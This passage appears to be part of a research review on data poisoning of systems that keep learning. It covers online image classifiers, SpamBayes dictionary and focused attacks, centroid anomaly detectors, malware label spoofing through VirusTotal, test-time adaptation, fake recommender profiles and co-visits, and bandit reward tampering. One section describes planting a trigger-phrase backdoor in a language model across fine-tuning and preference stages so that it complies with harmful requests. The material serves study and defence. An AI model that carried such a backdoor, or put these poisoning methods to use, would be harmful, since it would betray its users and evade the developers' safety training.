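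The federated version is also where an attacker could most plausibly see the model, because the server sends the current parameters to every participating device. An attacker who controls only some of the devices can choose their updates so that the total across all devices reaches the desired value. The attacker must know what the honest devices will send, and a limit on the size of each update makes this harder. When Pang and colleagues made their limit ten times tighter, accuracy after the trigger was 69.54% instead of 27.66%.

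*Catastrophic Learning* (Kluss, 2026) proposes six ways to poison a continually updated network so that it becomes worse at learning from future data. Tests of the current version can easily miss this damage because it affects a later round of training.

### A threshold in attack strength

Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, studied the state a learner eventually reaches if an attack never stops. They used a standard theoretical set-up in which one model, the teacher, supplies the correct labels and another, the student, learns from them. The attacker intercepts the labels and shifts them towards those of a target model. A number *C* determines how heavily the attacker is penalised for altering labels, so 1/*C* measures the strength of the attack.

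Under the best attack, a linear student that learns from very large batches settles at a fraction 1/(*C* + 1) of the way from the teacher to the target. The averaging example follows the same rule. A λ of 10 corresponds to *C* = 0.1, and 1/1.1 is 0.91, the value at which the far-sighted attacker held θ.

The distance changes smoothly with the strength of the attack, but accuracy changes abruptly. Suppose the attacker wants the student to get every answer backwards. A linear classifier decides by the sign of its score. As the student moves towards the target, its scores shrink but keep their sign until the halfway point, where *C* = 1. At *C* = 1.1 the student has moved 48% of the way and still gets everything right, but at *C* = 0.9 it has moved 53% of the way and gets everything wrong. A developer would get no warning from accuracy alone, but could see the scores shrinking.

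With smaller batches the fall is less abrupt, but the attack works better. At *C* = 1, a greedy attacker moves the student 50% of the way with very large batches, 55% with batches of ten and 75% with single items. Batch size matters because this attacker alters every item in a batch to the same degree, which suits a single item much better than it suits ten. An attacker who tailors the alteration to each label moves the student 75% of the way at any batch size.

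Margiotta and colleagues found that greedy attacks came close to clairvoyant ones, which seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues' results. The results differ because Margiotta and colleagues gave the next step extra weight to reflect how long a change to the parameters lasts. In the averaging example, a change fades over roughly ten steps, so the greedy attacker should multiply λ by ten. The attacker then pushes θ to 0.91 instead of 0.5, as far as the planner does. Calibrating the greedy attack this way makes the threat more practical, because it needs far less computing than planning 80 steps ahead.

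The collapse also appeared with real images. Margiotta and colleagues attacked two models that told handwritten 1s from 7s and two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet18, that told cats from dogs. In all four, accuracy fell sharply once the attack passed a critical strength. Only the last layer of the larger networks was learning, so attacking them was more like attacking a small model with well-prepared inputs than attacking a whole deep network.

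### When the attacker controls only a few inputs

Most of these experiments let the attacker alter every input, at least for a time. Pang and colleagues calculate that their 1,000 poisoned updates made up only 4.76% of all the data the model had trained on, but their attacker controlled every batch during the preparation. An ordinary user of a busy service would supply only a small share of each batch.

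In the averaging example, an attacker who controls a random 5% of inputs moves θ, on average, to 5% of the value they send. To hold θ at 1, they must send inputs of 20. If the system rejects inputs above 2, the attacker cannot hold θ above 0.1 on average, however long the attack lasts.

Margiotta and colleagues' formula gives a similar answer. With large batches, the effective value of *C* is ten times higher for an attacker who controls a tenth of the labels. At *C* = 1, the student then moves 9% of the way to the target instead of 50%, and the collapse requires an attack ten times as strong. This estimate somewhat favours the defender, because they assumed that the attacker doesn't know how much clean data there is and so can't compensate for it.

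Accumulative poisoning kept more of its effect when fewer images were altered. When Pang and colleagues altered only a tenth of the images in each batch, the final update lowered accuracy by 6.2 points, compared with 12.0 when they altered all of them.

An attacker who can see the model's weights may need even less poisoned data. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) tested an attacker who saw the current weights at every update, but not the honest data in the batch. The attacker worked out the most harmful gradient, then searched for images that would produce a similar one. At a poisoning rate of 1%, three out of four training runs of a small image network broke down completely.

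That result depended heavily on the rule used to update the network. The attack failed to break training when the learner used Adam, which rescales gradients and so prevents sudden jumps. Even at a poisoning rate of 20%, the best accuracy fell only from 67.1% to between 61% and 63%, although the network needed 17 to 34 passes through the data to reach it instead of 4. The attack was also much weaker against a small vision transformer, and against the original network when the poisoned images had to look like real ones. Developers usually train transformers with rules like Adam, so we can infer little about them from the 1% figure.

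In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) studied the defender's side. Their attacker controls 1% to 5% of inputs, sees everything and reacts at every step. For averages and linear classifiers, they calculated a limit on the long-run harm any such attacker can do, and all the attacks they tried stayed below it. They also applied the method to a simple reward model, a linear scorer on top of a fixed language model, but left deep networks to future work.

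### When the attacker cannot see the model

Bose and colleagues assume an attacker who sees every parameter because they want a guarantee against the worst case, though they concede that such an attacker may seem unrealistic.

The more delicate an attack is, the more it loses without that view. Pushing an average hardly requires it. An attacker who knows the step size can send seven 2s without observing the system and be sure of the result. If the attacker believes the step size is 0.1 but it is 0.05, θ reaches only 0.60 after seven steps. The attacker could see the shortfall by checking the system's output once, and make it up with seven more inputs.

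Accumulative poisoning is much more delicate because the attacker has to know how the gradient on a particular batch compares with the gradient on test data at the model's exact current parameters, and how each update will change that comparison. A rough idea of the model would probably not be enough. Neither Pang and colleagues nor Margiotta and colleagues tested their attacks on image classifiers whose parameters were hidden from the attacker.

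An attacker who cannot inspect the target model usually trains a substitute on similar data and plans the attack against it, hoping the attack will also work on the target. *Transfer-based Adversarial Poisoning Attacks for Online (MIMO-)Deep Receviers* (2024) proposes this method against radio receivers that keep learning from the signals they pick up. If the target updates constantly, however, the substitute will grow less like it unless the attacker can keep correcting the substitute. Bouaziz and colleagues list attacks through a substitute as future work. In reinforcement learning, *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (2024) does not assume that the attacker knows how the environment behaves, but it does assume that the attacker can intercept and change the learner's data.

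### Larger models and poison spread over stages

The image classifiers in these studies are tiny by current standards, and none of the studies attacked the training of a large language model step by step. The closest recent work is *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used language models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to examine how an attacker should divide poisoned data between successive stages of training.

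In the first stage of training, the model learned from example answers, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests, and in the second from pairs of answers with one marked as better. The attacker wanted to plant a backdoor that would make the model comply with harmful requests whenever the prompt contained a certain phrase. In the first stage, the attacker replaced some refusals with harmful answers, and in the second, swapped the better and worse answers in some pairs. In both stages, the attacker added the phrase to the prompts of the altered examples.

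Poisoning only the first stage appeared effective until the second stage, when clean training on preferences suppressed the backdoor. On the smallest model, even a first-stage poisoning rate of 4% had no effect by the end. Poisoning only the preference pairs, at a rate of 1.5%, gave a success rate of 92.8%. Poisoning 0.5% of the first stage and 1% of the second gave 100%. The timing mattered more than the total, since 2% in the first stage and 0.5% in the second gave only 60.8%. These rates can't be added to count the poisoned items because they refer to datasets of different sizes; 0.5% of the refusals, for example, is only about 22 examples.

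The results were more striking when the second stage trained a separate reward model and then used reinforcement learning. Poisoning either stage alone achieved almost nothing, but poisoning both succeeded on all but the smallest models. The clean stage had left the backdoor dormant, and later poison could reactivate it. When Sanderson and colleagues put a full stage of clean preference training between the two poisoned ones, however, the later poison no longer reactivated the backdoor.

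Sanderson and colleagues studied an attacker who fixed all the poisoned data before training began and never saw how the model responded. An attacker who could query the model between stages could check whether the first batch of poisoned data still affected it and adjust the second, but the researchers did not test this.

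## Poisoning spam filters, malware classifiers and anomaly detectors

Most of the attacks on image classifiers assumed that the attacker could see the model's parameters. Many security systems are easier to attack from outside because they learn by counting or averaging, so anyone who knows the learning rule can roughly predict how a new example will change them. The classic example is SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter that had been downloaded over 700,000 times. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed that an attacker who knew little more than the language of its users' email could make the filter useless.

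### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes splits each email into tokens, which are mostly words, and counts how many spam and legitimate emails in its training set contain each one. The raw score of a word *w* compares how common the word is in the two kinds of mail:

score(w) = (share of spam with w) / (share of spam with w + share of legitimate mail with w)

A word scores 0 if it occurs only in legitimate mail, 1 if it occurs only in spam, and 0.5 if it is equally common in both.

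A word that has occurred in only one or two emails is weak evidence, so SpamBayes pulls its score towards a starting value *x*. If N(w) training emails contain the word, the adjusted score is

f(w) = [s × x + N(w) × score(w)] / [s + N(w)]

where *s* sets how many emails' worth of weight the starting value gets.

SpamBayes scores a whole message using up to 150 words whose own scores are furthest from 0.5, ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines these word scores into a number between 0 and 1, using a standard statistical test that treats the words as independent. By default, SpamBayes labels a message legitimate up to 0.15, spam above 0.9, and "unsure" in between. Nelson and colleagues count a legitimate email marked "unsure" as nearly as bad as one marked spam, because the user has to check the "unsure" messages by hand.

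### The dictionary attack

The dictionary attack is the indiscriminate padding attack described earlier, with an entire dictionary as the padding. The next time the filter retrains, perhaps a week later, it learns from the attack emails as examples of spam. Nelson and colleagues assumed that the attacker could write the body of an email but not choose its headers, and could never get an attack email labelled as legitimate.

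Suppose the training set has 10,000 emails, half of them spam, and the attacker adds 101. The raw scores of a rare word and a common word then change as follows:

| Word | Legitimate emails with the word | Spam with the word, before and after | Raw score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 5 | 0 → 101 | 0 → 0.95 |
| Common | 2,000 | 200 → 301 | 0.09 → 0.13 |

The attack emails make up about 2% of all spam, so they raise the share of spam containing each dictionary word by about two percentage points. The rare word occurs in 0.1% of legitimate mail, so its spam score becomes 2 / (2 + 0.1), or about 0.95. The common word occurs in 40% of legitimate mail, so the extra two points barely change its score.

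SpamBayes adds to the effect by choosing the words with the most extreme scores, so a rare word at 0.95 takes precedence over a common one at 0.13. A word that the filter hasn't seen in training has a neutral score and doesn't affect the decision, but after the attack it becomes some of the strongest evidence of spam. Legitimate emails contain many words that are rare in the training set, such as surnames, product names and technical terms, and any that are on the attacker's word list will now count against the message.

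A few such words can be enough to change how SpamBayes labels a message. With the starting value *x* at 0.5 and *s* at 1, the overall score of a legitimate message that contains only the two words in the table rises from 0.03 to 0.60, which moves it from legitimate to unsure. If the message contains three more rare words of the same kind, it scores 0.96 and SpamBayes labels it spam.

Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on a public collection of real email, drawn largely from the energy company Enron. One version used an English dictionary of 98,568 words. Another used the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, a network of online discussion groups, and did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings. Adding 101 attack emails from the Usenet version to a training set of 10,000 made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues judged that most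 users would gain nothing from such a filter.

The 1% poisoning rate understates the size of the attack because each attack email was extremely long. At 204 emails, or 2% of the messages, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail. A limit on the length of training emails would have exposed it, though an attacker could respond by using a shorter list of well-chosen words.

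The damage would also last. If SpamBayes keeps all its old counts and the rare word still appears in one legitimate email in a thousand, the word's score returns to 0.5 only after the filter has trained on about 101,000 spam emails in total, about 20 times as many as it had after the attack. Deleting the attack emails and retraining would be much quicker, but someone would first have to identify them.

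Other filters share the weakness, though it is uncertain to what degree. *Availability Attack Case Study* (2019), a book chapter on the same attacks, says that BogoFilter, the Thunderbird email program's filter and the learning component of SpamAssassin use essentially the same algorithm. It adds that the harm depends on how much weight each product gives to the learned score. SpamAssassin, for instance, combines it with other tests. The SpamBayes results are therefore a poor basis for predicting how a large commercial filter would respond, even though attackers have targeted Gmail's filter in documented incidents.

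### The focused attack

Users soon notice a dictionary attack because their mail disappears. A focused attack targets one expected message by padding spam with words likely to appear in it. In Nelson and colleagues' example, a contractor tries to stop a client from seeing a rival's bid by padding spam with the names of the rival, its products and its employees.

They tested this on 20 randomly chosen legitimate emails, adding 300 attack emails to a mailbox of 5,000 messages. The attack emails equalled 6% of the original mailbox, although the paper prints 16%. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in the target email, the filter changed its classification in 60% of cases. With 100 attack emails and half the words guessed, it misclassified the target in 32% of cases. Twenty targets is a small sample, so these percentages are rough.

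A partial guess is enough because the scores of words the attacker misses barely change. A word that occurs in ten of 2,500 spam emails and ten of 2,500 legitimate ones has a neutral score of 0.50. Its score rises to 0.97 if the 300 attack emails include it, but falls only to 0.47 if they leave it out, because the word then appears in a slightly smaller share of the spam. SpamBayes ignores scores that close to neutral.

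The focused attack is also harder to detect. Reject On Negative Impact, a defence that drops training emails that worsen the filter's performance, removed every dictionary attack email in a small test. But it could not distinguish focused attack emails from ordinary spam, because the message they target has not arrived yet.

### Moving an anomaly detector's centre

Unlike a spam filter, which needs examples of spam, an anomaly detector learns only from normal traffic and flags whatever lies too far from it, so it can catch attacks nobody has seen before. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies a simple version that several intrusion-detection systems have used. This detector turns each web request into a point, keeps the average of past points as its centre, and flags any new point more than a distance *r* from it. Normal traffic drifts, so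 the detector updates the centre with each point it accepts.

An attacker has an exploit that lies outside the boundary. Sending it now would raise an alarm, so the attacker first sends requests that fall just inside the boundary on the side nearest the exploit. Each one pulls the centre slightly towards the exploit, and the boundary moves with it. Eventually the exploit falls inside it, and the detector accepts the exploit as normal.

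If the attacker supplies all the traffic, the effort depends on how many old points the detector keeps. If a detector starts with *n* points and keeps every point it receives, each new one has less weight than the last, and moving the centre by *D* radii takes at least n × (e^D − 1) points. A detector with a fixed window of *n* points can follow drift, but an attacker can move its centre the same distance with only n × D points. Moving the centre three radii therefore takes at least about 19*n* points if the detector keeps everything, but only 3*n* if it has a fixed window. Having the fixed-window detector replace the most similar old point, instead of the oldest, did not help protect it. In tests of that rule on real web traffic, attackers never had to overwrite more than about a third of the original points.

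The picture changes when honest traffic keeps arriving. Put the average of honest points at 0 and the detector's centre at *c*, and let the attacker supply a share *p* of the accepted points. After each point *x*, the detector computes

new c = c + (x − c) / n

The attacker's best choice is a point at the edge, x = c + r, which moves the centre forward by r/n. An honest point is at 0 on average, so it moves the centre back by c/n. The average change per point is therefore

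[p × r − (1 − p) × c] / n

At the start *c* is 0 and only the attacker's term counts. As the centre moves away, the honest points pull it back harder, and the two terms balance when

c = p × r / (1 − p)

An attacker who supplies a tenth of the accepted points can move the centre by at most about 0.11*r* on average, however long the attack lasts. The limit is about 0.05*r* for a twentieth of the points and *r* for half. If the detector accepted only points within *r* of the honest average, an attacker with a tenth of the points could move the centre by only 0.1*r*. The limit of 0.11*r* is slightly higher because the boundary moves with the centre.

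With a window of 1,000 points and *p* at 0.1, the centre covers 63% of the distance to this limit after about 1,100 points and 95% after about 3,300.

### When the limit fails

This limit assumes that the detector accepts every honest point. Suppose some normal requests lie at 0.95*r* from the honest average, on the side away from the exploit. Once the centre has moved more than 0.05*r* towards the exploit, those requests fall outside the boundary. The detector flags them and does not learn from them, so the first honest points it excludes are those that would have pulled the centre back most. The attacker's share of the accepted points then rises, even if the attacker sends no more points than before. This moves the centre further and excludes more honest points, so the process can reinforce itself.

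Kloft and Laskov extended their proof to this case. If the attacker sends a share *p* of all traffic and the detector rejects at most a share α of honest points, the average displacement is at most

r × [p + α × (1 − p)] / [(1 − p) × (1 − α)]

When *p* is 0.1, the bound is 0.12*r* if the detector rejects 0.5% of honest points, 0.17*r* if it rejects 5%, and 0.39*r* if it rejects 20%. Operators therefore have reason to monitor the false-alarm rate. In the model, once that rate passes α, the operator restores a safe version and temporarily switches learning off.

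The attacker's share *p* also varies through the day. An attacker who sends 100 requests an hour supplies 10% of the traffic when honest users send 900 an hour, but 50% at night when honest users send only 100. A small window makes this worse, because data from a few quiet hours could replace much of its contents.

Whether a displacement of 0.11*r* is enough to hide an exploit depends on how far outside the boundary the exploit lies. Kloft and Laskov measured this distance for 20 kinds of attack on web servers, using 2,950 real requests as normal traffic. All 20 lay close to the boundary, between 0.06*r* and 0.18*r* beyond it. To hide one, an attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit, and 10% would be enough for five of the 20. A simulation agreed well with the theory. For an exploit with a calculated threshold of 15.2%, the attack failed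 at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

Kloft and Laskov argue that the cost of generating 5% of a busy website's traffic would deter attackers who are after money. A small site has less protection because it has less traffic. However, Kloft and Laskov assumed that the attacker knew the detector's exact state throughout. Real requests are also harder to craft than points in a diagram because the server has to accept them, and those built for these tests could be conspicuously long.

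### Harmless apps with malicious labels

An attacker needs a steady share of traffic to hold an average in place, but a few files can be enough to mislead a malware classifier about one program. The weak point is the source of the labels. Malware changes constantly, and the main remedy, according to *Trident* (2026), is to retrain classifiers periodically on newly labelled files. People cannot label them all. *DRMD* (2025) cites older estimates that developers submit up to 10,000 apps a day to Google's app store, while an average company can review about 80 files a day by hand.

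Many developers and researchers therefore take their labels from VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with dozens of antivirus engines. They typically treat a file as malware if more than a set number of engines flag it. Anyone can upload a file, and paying subscribers can download the files and the verdicts.

In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) exploited this with an attack they call label spoofing. They took harmless Android apps and added a tiny file that antivirus engines recognise as malware. The file never runs, so the app remains harmless, but many engines flag the whole app. The researchers put the file in a part of the app that common malware classifiers do not examine, so these classifiers train on the features of a harmless app with the label "malicious".

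Researchers added a file to each of 160 apps and uploaded them to VirusTotal. Every app was flagged, on average by 13 of 62 engines. To check whether repackaging had caused this, they also uploaded 20,284 apps that they had unpacked and rebuilt without the extra file, and no engine flagged any of them. This is strong evidence that an outsider can obtain a false label on demand.

The evidence for the next stage is weaker, because Lan and colleagues simulated it to avoid polluting datasets that other people use. They trained five classifiers on about 33,000 apps, half of them malware, and first tried an indiscriminate attack. False labels on 1% of the training set had modest effects. When each classifier was set to give false alarms on 1% of harmless apps, none lost more than two percentage points of its detection rate. At a stricter setting of 0.1%, a neural network's detection rate fell from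 54.9% to 43.3%, but its results also varied widely between training runs. The paper calls this denial of service, which seems too strong for a 1% poisoning rate. With false labels on 10% of the training set, however, the network's detection rate at the looser setting fell from 90.3% to 56.6%.

The targeted attack worked much better. Lan and colleagues chose TikTok as the victim and added five slightly different versions of it, all labelled as malware, which made up 0.015% of the training data. The table gives the share of runs in which the classifier flagged the real TikTok app. The names in brackets are the methods that turn an app into numbers.

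| Classifier | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (Drebin) | 100% | 0% |
| Boosted decision trees (Drebin) | 100% | 0% |
| Neural network (Drebin) | 80% | 60% |
| Random forest (MaMaDroid) | 100% | 90% |
| Random forest (MalScan) | 100% | 80% |

The detection rate for other malware stayed about the same in most cases, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably not reveal the attack. The attack's success depended heavily on the false-alarm setting. At the stricter setting, the linear classifier never flagged TikTok, even with 1,000 poisoned versions. The boosted trees flagged it in half the runs with 50 versions and in every run with 500.

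Five files can have this effect for much the same reason that rare words make the attack on SpamBayes work. Few apps in the training set closely resemble TikTok, so five near-copies supply most of the evidence about apps like it. The poisoning rate across the whole dataset is therefore a poor guide to the attacker's influence on those apps. Near-copies also seem to defeat a check that removes training apps whose labels disagree with those of their nearest neighbours. When Lan and colleagues tried this check, 100 poisoned versions of TikTok mostly had each other as neighbours. At the looser setting, the attack still succeeded in at least 90% of runs.

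Some of this would be harder in practice. Lan and colleagues created the five versions by changing the numbers that describe TikTok, without building five working apps. Altering an app breaks its developer's digital signature, which a careful dataset builder could check. The attack also depends on the classifier's developer collecting those particular uploads. However, a reported poisoning incident has already involved VirusTotal.

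### Spoofing labels in both directions

Lan and colleagues could only make harmless software look malicious, and they relied on a part of the app that classifiers ignore. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed both restrictions for programs in general. Its attack exploits the fact that an antivirus engine may react to a few specific bytes, whereas a machine-learning classifier usually uses features of the whole file. A very small change can therefore reverse the antivirus label while leaving those features almost unchanged.

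This makes an integrity attack possible. The attacker alters a copy of a piece of malware until the antivirus engines label it harmless, and lets the copy enter a training set with that label. The classifier learns to accept similar files, including the original malware. The altered copy does not have to work as malware, because the attacker uses it only to corrupt the training.

Yang, Wang and colleagues tested 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs with eight classifiers and with 13 antivirus engines run in a controlled setting that imitated VirusTotal. After training on the poisoned files, the classifiers misclassified an average of 92% of the original programs, with a poisoning rate of 0.06% per program. Their accuracy on other files hardly changed. On VirusTotal itself, the harmless programs received enough detections to pass the usual thresholds for malware. The altered malware received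 far fewer detections than before, but the researchers describe this only as a potential risk. So the evidence that an outsider could damage a harmless program's reputation is better than the evidence that an outsider could get malware accepted.

The problem extends well beyond one website because published datasets reuse its labels. EMBER, a widely used dataset for training malware classifiers, takes its labels from VirusTotal results, and other large datasets use labels from several antivirus companies.

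Having people check the labels would block this attack for the files they check. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) considers a system in which a drift detector picks out the files that least resemble the training data. Analysts examine a limited number of them, typically 500 in the experiments, and the classifier retrains on files with correct labels. An attacker can still upload harmless files that contain a chosen pattern, hoping the classifier will learn to treat the pattern as a sign of safety and later accept malware that contains it. The harmless files must look unusual enough for the drift detector to select them for training, but the malware must later look ordinary enough that it isn't sent to the analysts. Retraining may help the attacker, because the drift detector learns from the same files.

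### Models that adapt to unlabelled inputs

Some models learn in use without labels, so an attacker has no labels to fake. In test-time adaptation, an image classifier adjusts its parameters to the images that users submit. This helps when conditions change, such as when fog or a faulty lens degrades a camera's pictures. A common method adjusts the parameters to make the classifier's predictions more confident. If many people share the model, one user's images can affect the answers others get.

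In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argued that earlier studies had exaggerated the danger by letting attackers see other users' images or the model's current parameters. Their attacker knows only the original model, which is often public, and the answers to his own queries. He uses those answers to keep a substitute model up to date, and uses the substitute to design slightly altered images.

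They measured the error on other users' images, using small photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage. Without adaptation, the classifier got 43.8% wrong. TENT, a simple method that maximises confidence, reduced this to 19.7%, but the strongest attack raised it to 73.9%, much worse than without adaptation. CoTTA keeps a running average of its parameters so that no single batch changes them much. Its error was 16.5% without an attack and rose to only 18.3% under the worst attack, or 20.9% when the attacker sent the poisoned images in concentrated bursts.

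On a larger image set with 1,000 categories, the attack on TENT did less damage. It raised the error from 63.5% to 78.0%, still below the 82.1% of a model that did not adapt. The choice between adapting and freezing a model therefore depends on the method and the task as well as the threat.

Against TENT on the smaller images, an attack using the substitute model did about as much damage as one using the model's real parameters (73.9% error versus 73.6%). The attacker could correct the substitute with each new answer, which helped keep it from going out of date as the model updated. Against some better-protected methods, access to the real parameters still gave the attacker an advantage of several percentage points.

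Averaging gives less protection against a more selective attack. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, tried to make a classifier give a chosen wrong answer only for images that carried a certain pattern, much like a backdoor. They succeeded about 90% of the time against methods without averaging, while the overall mix of predictions stayed close to normal. CoTTA cut the success rate to about 13%, but it rose to about 41% when they also blurred, cropped or flipped the poisoned images. The attacker's images must reach the model in the same batch as the victim's, which is a demanding condition.

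## Poisoning ratings, clicks and rewards

Recommender systems learn from what people rate, click, watch and buy, because nobody can look up which film a person would enjoy next the way someone could check the label of a photograph or a suspicious file. Fake accounts and scripts can produce all of these signals.

### Fake profiles in a ratings table

Many recommenders start from a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Most cells are empty, and the system fills them with predictions based on people with similar tastes. Suppose a small service wants to predict what Ana would think of a new film:

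| User | Film A | Film B | Film C | New film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 1 | ? |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Cal | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Dee | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Fake 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Fake 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

To predict Ana's rating of the new film, the service adds up the differences between her ratings of films A, B and C and each other user's, then averages the new film's ratings from the two closest users. Without the fake accounts, the closest users are Ben (1 star away) and Cal (2 stars away), and the prediction is 2. The fake accounts match Ana exactly, so they displace Ben and Cal and the prediction rises to 5. If the fake accounts had given the film one star, the prediction would have fallen to 1. Someone with Dee's tastes would get a prediction of 3 with or without the fake accounts, because the closest users would still be Dee and Cal.

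Researchers call this a shilling attack, according to *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018). Real attackers rarely know Ana's ratings, so they need a rule for filling in the rest of each fake profile. *Uplift Modeling for Target User Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2024) lists four standard rules. A random attack picks the other items at random, an average attack gives each item roughly its average rating, a bandwagon attack uses popular items, and a segment attack uses items that a particular group likes. Newer methods calculate the entries instead, adjusting them to suit the attacker's goal and then rounding them to values the service accepts.

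Star ratings let an attacker demote an item directly, as in the mass one-star ratings of the CNN app. But services more often rely on implicit feedback such as purchases and views. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) describes the usual format, in which 1 means that a user interacted with an item and 0 means only that the user's opinion of it is unknown. A fake account therefore cannot record dislike and can lower an item's ranking only by raising others.

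Fake profiles can be detectable because they resemble each other. *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (2020) found that fake users could form clusters in a recommender's internal representation of its users, so a defender who identifies a few of them can look for more nearby. However, the fake users in one of the optimised attacks had almost the same distribution of items as normal users.

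### Fake views on live services

Some recommenders need no ratings at all. A list headed "People who viewed this also viewed" can come from counting co-visits, the times that people viewed two items in the same session. Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, give the similarity formula that YouTube had published for its recommender:

similarity of two videos = co-visits / (views of one × views of the other)

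An attacker who wants a target video to appear beside another video, called the anchor, can view the two together many times. The anchor's own view count affects every candidate equally, so a candidate's rank depends on the share of its views that are co-visits with the anchor. Suppose the last video on the anchor's list has 10,000 views, of which 400 (4%) are co-visits. A target with 1,000 views and no co-visits needs only 42 fake ones to beat it, since 42/1,042 is just over 4%. Amazon's published method divides by the square root of the product of the two view counts, which favours obscure items less, so the attacker would need 135 fake co-visits in the same example.

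Demoting a video takes more work because an attacker cannot delete honest co-visits. To remove the fifth video from a list of nine, the attacker has to move the videos ranked sixth to tenth above it.

Yang and colleagues tested the attack on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. They spent about a week estimating how the recommenders worked and three weeks trying to promote 20 items and demote 20 on each service. They used one ordinary server and a VPN subscription, which cost about $10 a month and let them switch between more than 100 internet addresses. On YouTube they limited themselves to about 2,400 fake co-visits every 12 hours and played each video for about three minutes so that the view would count.

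After three weeks, each promoted YouTube video appeared beside more than 200 anchor videos on average, which together had more than 600,000 views. The attack succeeded on more than half of the anchors it targeted, for both promotion and demotion. On Yelp, a promoted restaurant appeared beside more than 20 others on average, and on LinkedIn a promoted person gained about 15 appearances. eBay gave much more weight to registered users, so the researchers opened ten fake accounts there. Their success rate was lower on eBay than on YouTube, which they attributed to eBay hiding its view counts.

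These results are good evidence that outsiders with few resources could change what live services recommended. They are weaker evidence of how much an attacker would have gained, because the researchers counted appearances on lists and not the clicks or sales that followed. The researchers also chose YouTube anchors with only 500 to 10,000 views, since more popular ones would have needed more fake traffic than their server could supply. The experiment changed what real users saw, although the researchers kept it small and reported the attacks to the companies.

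The study is also old. At the time, YouTube was already introducing a recommender based on deep learning, and Yang and colleagues did not know whether their attack would work on it. Huang, Mu and colleagues later designed attacks for such systems in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021).

Showing less precise view counts might help a little. In a simulation, Yang and colleagues replaced exact counts with ranges 2,000 views wide, which reduced the attack's effect by about 40%. Limiting each account's influence would address the problem more directly.

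### Steering a bandit by changing its rewards

A system that learns only from past behaviour never learns whether people would like something it has not shown them. A bandit algorithm learns this by repeatedly choosing among options with unknown average payoffs, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A news site has the same problem when it picks a headline for each visitor and records a click as a reward of 1 and no click as 0.

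Regret is the expected reward from always choosing the best option, minus the algorithm's expected reward. If 6% of visitors click on one headline and 5% on another, showing the weaker one adds 0.01 to the regret each time. Good algorithms choose worse options less and less often, so their regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million raises the natural logarithm from 9.2 to 13.8.

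*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that exploits the algorithm's efficiency. The attacker sees each choice and its reward, and can change the reward before the algorithm receives it. The attacker wants the algorithm to favour an inferior option, the target, and so lowers the reward whenever the algorithm chooses anything else. Once the target looks best, the algorithm seldom tries the alternatives, so the attacker seldom has to act. If the attacker raised the target's rewards instead, a successful attack would require changes in nearly every round.

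The simplest algorithm they attacked is ε-greedy. In most rounds, it chooses the option with the highest average reward so far. With a small probability ε, it explores by picking an option at random. Often, ε shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the round number.

Suppose the target has an average reward of 0.4 and the attacker wants to keep the rival's recorded average at 0.3 or below. The gap allows for error, because the attacker has to estimate the true averages from the rewards seen so far. The algorithm has already chosen the rival twice, and the altered rewards add up to 0.6. It then explores by choosing the rival a third time and earns 0.6. Recording the true reward would raise the rival's average to 1.2/3 = 0.4, level with the target. The attacker reports 0.3 instead, so the average stays at 0.9/3 = 0.3 and the algorithm returns to the target in the next round.

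The attacker therefore needs to alter rewards only when exploration happens to pick the rival. If ε is 1/*t*, the algorithm explores about ten times in 10,000 rounds, and with two options it picks the rival in about five of those. Over a million rounds, it picks the rival only about seven times. Jun and colleagues' simulation fits this calculation. The algorithm chose the inferior option in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack, compared with 6 without an attack.

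They also attacked UCB (upper confidence bound), which gives each option a larger bonus the less often the algorithm has tried it. A large alteration near the start lowers the rival's average so far that the slowly growing bonus takes a very long time to make up for it. UCB chose the target in all but two of ten million rounds.

Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, showed that an attacker doesn't need to know which algorithm the system uses. Their attack estimates how much better each rival option is than the target, adds an allowance for error and subtracts the total from the rival's reward. It works on any algorithm whose regret grows logarithmically, and the total change to the rewards also grows logarithmically. They also studied an attack on a website that updates its algorithm overnight, in which the attacker edits the day's records just before the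 update. In 1,000 simulated trials, the target was always the worst of five options, and every attack succeeded. Measured by the square root of the sum of squares, the changes were less than 10% of the size of the original rewards for ε-greedy and less than 2% for UCB.

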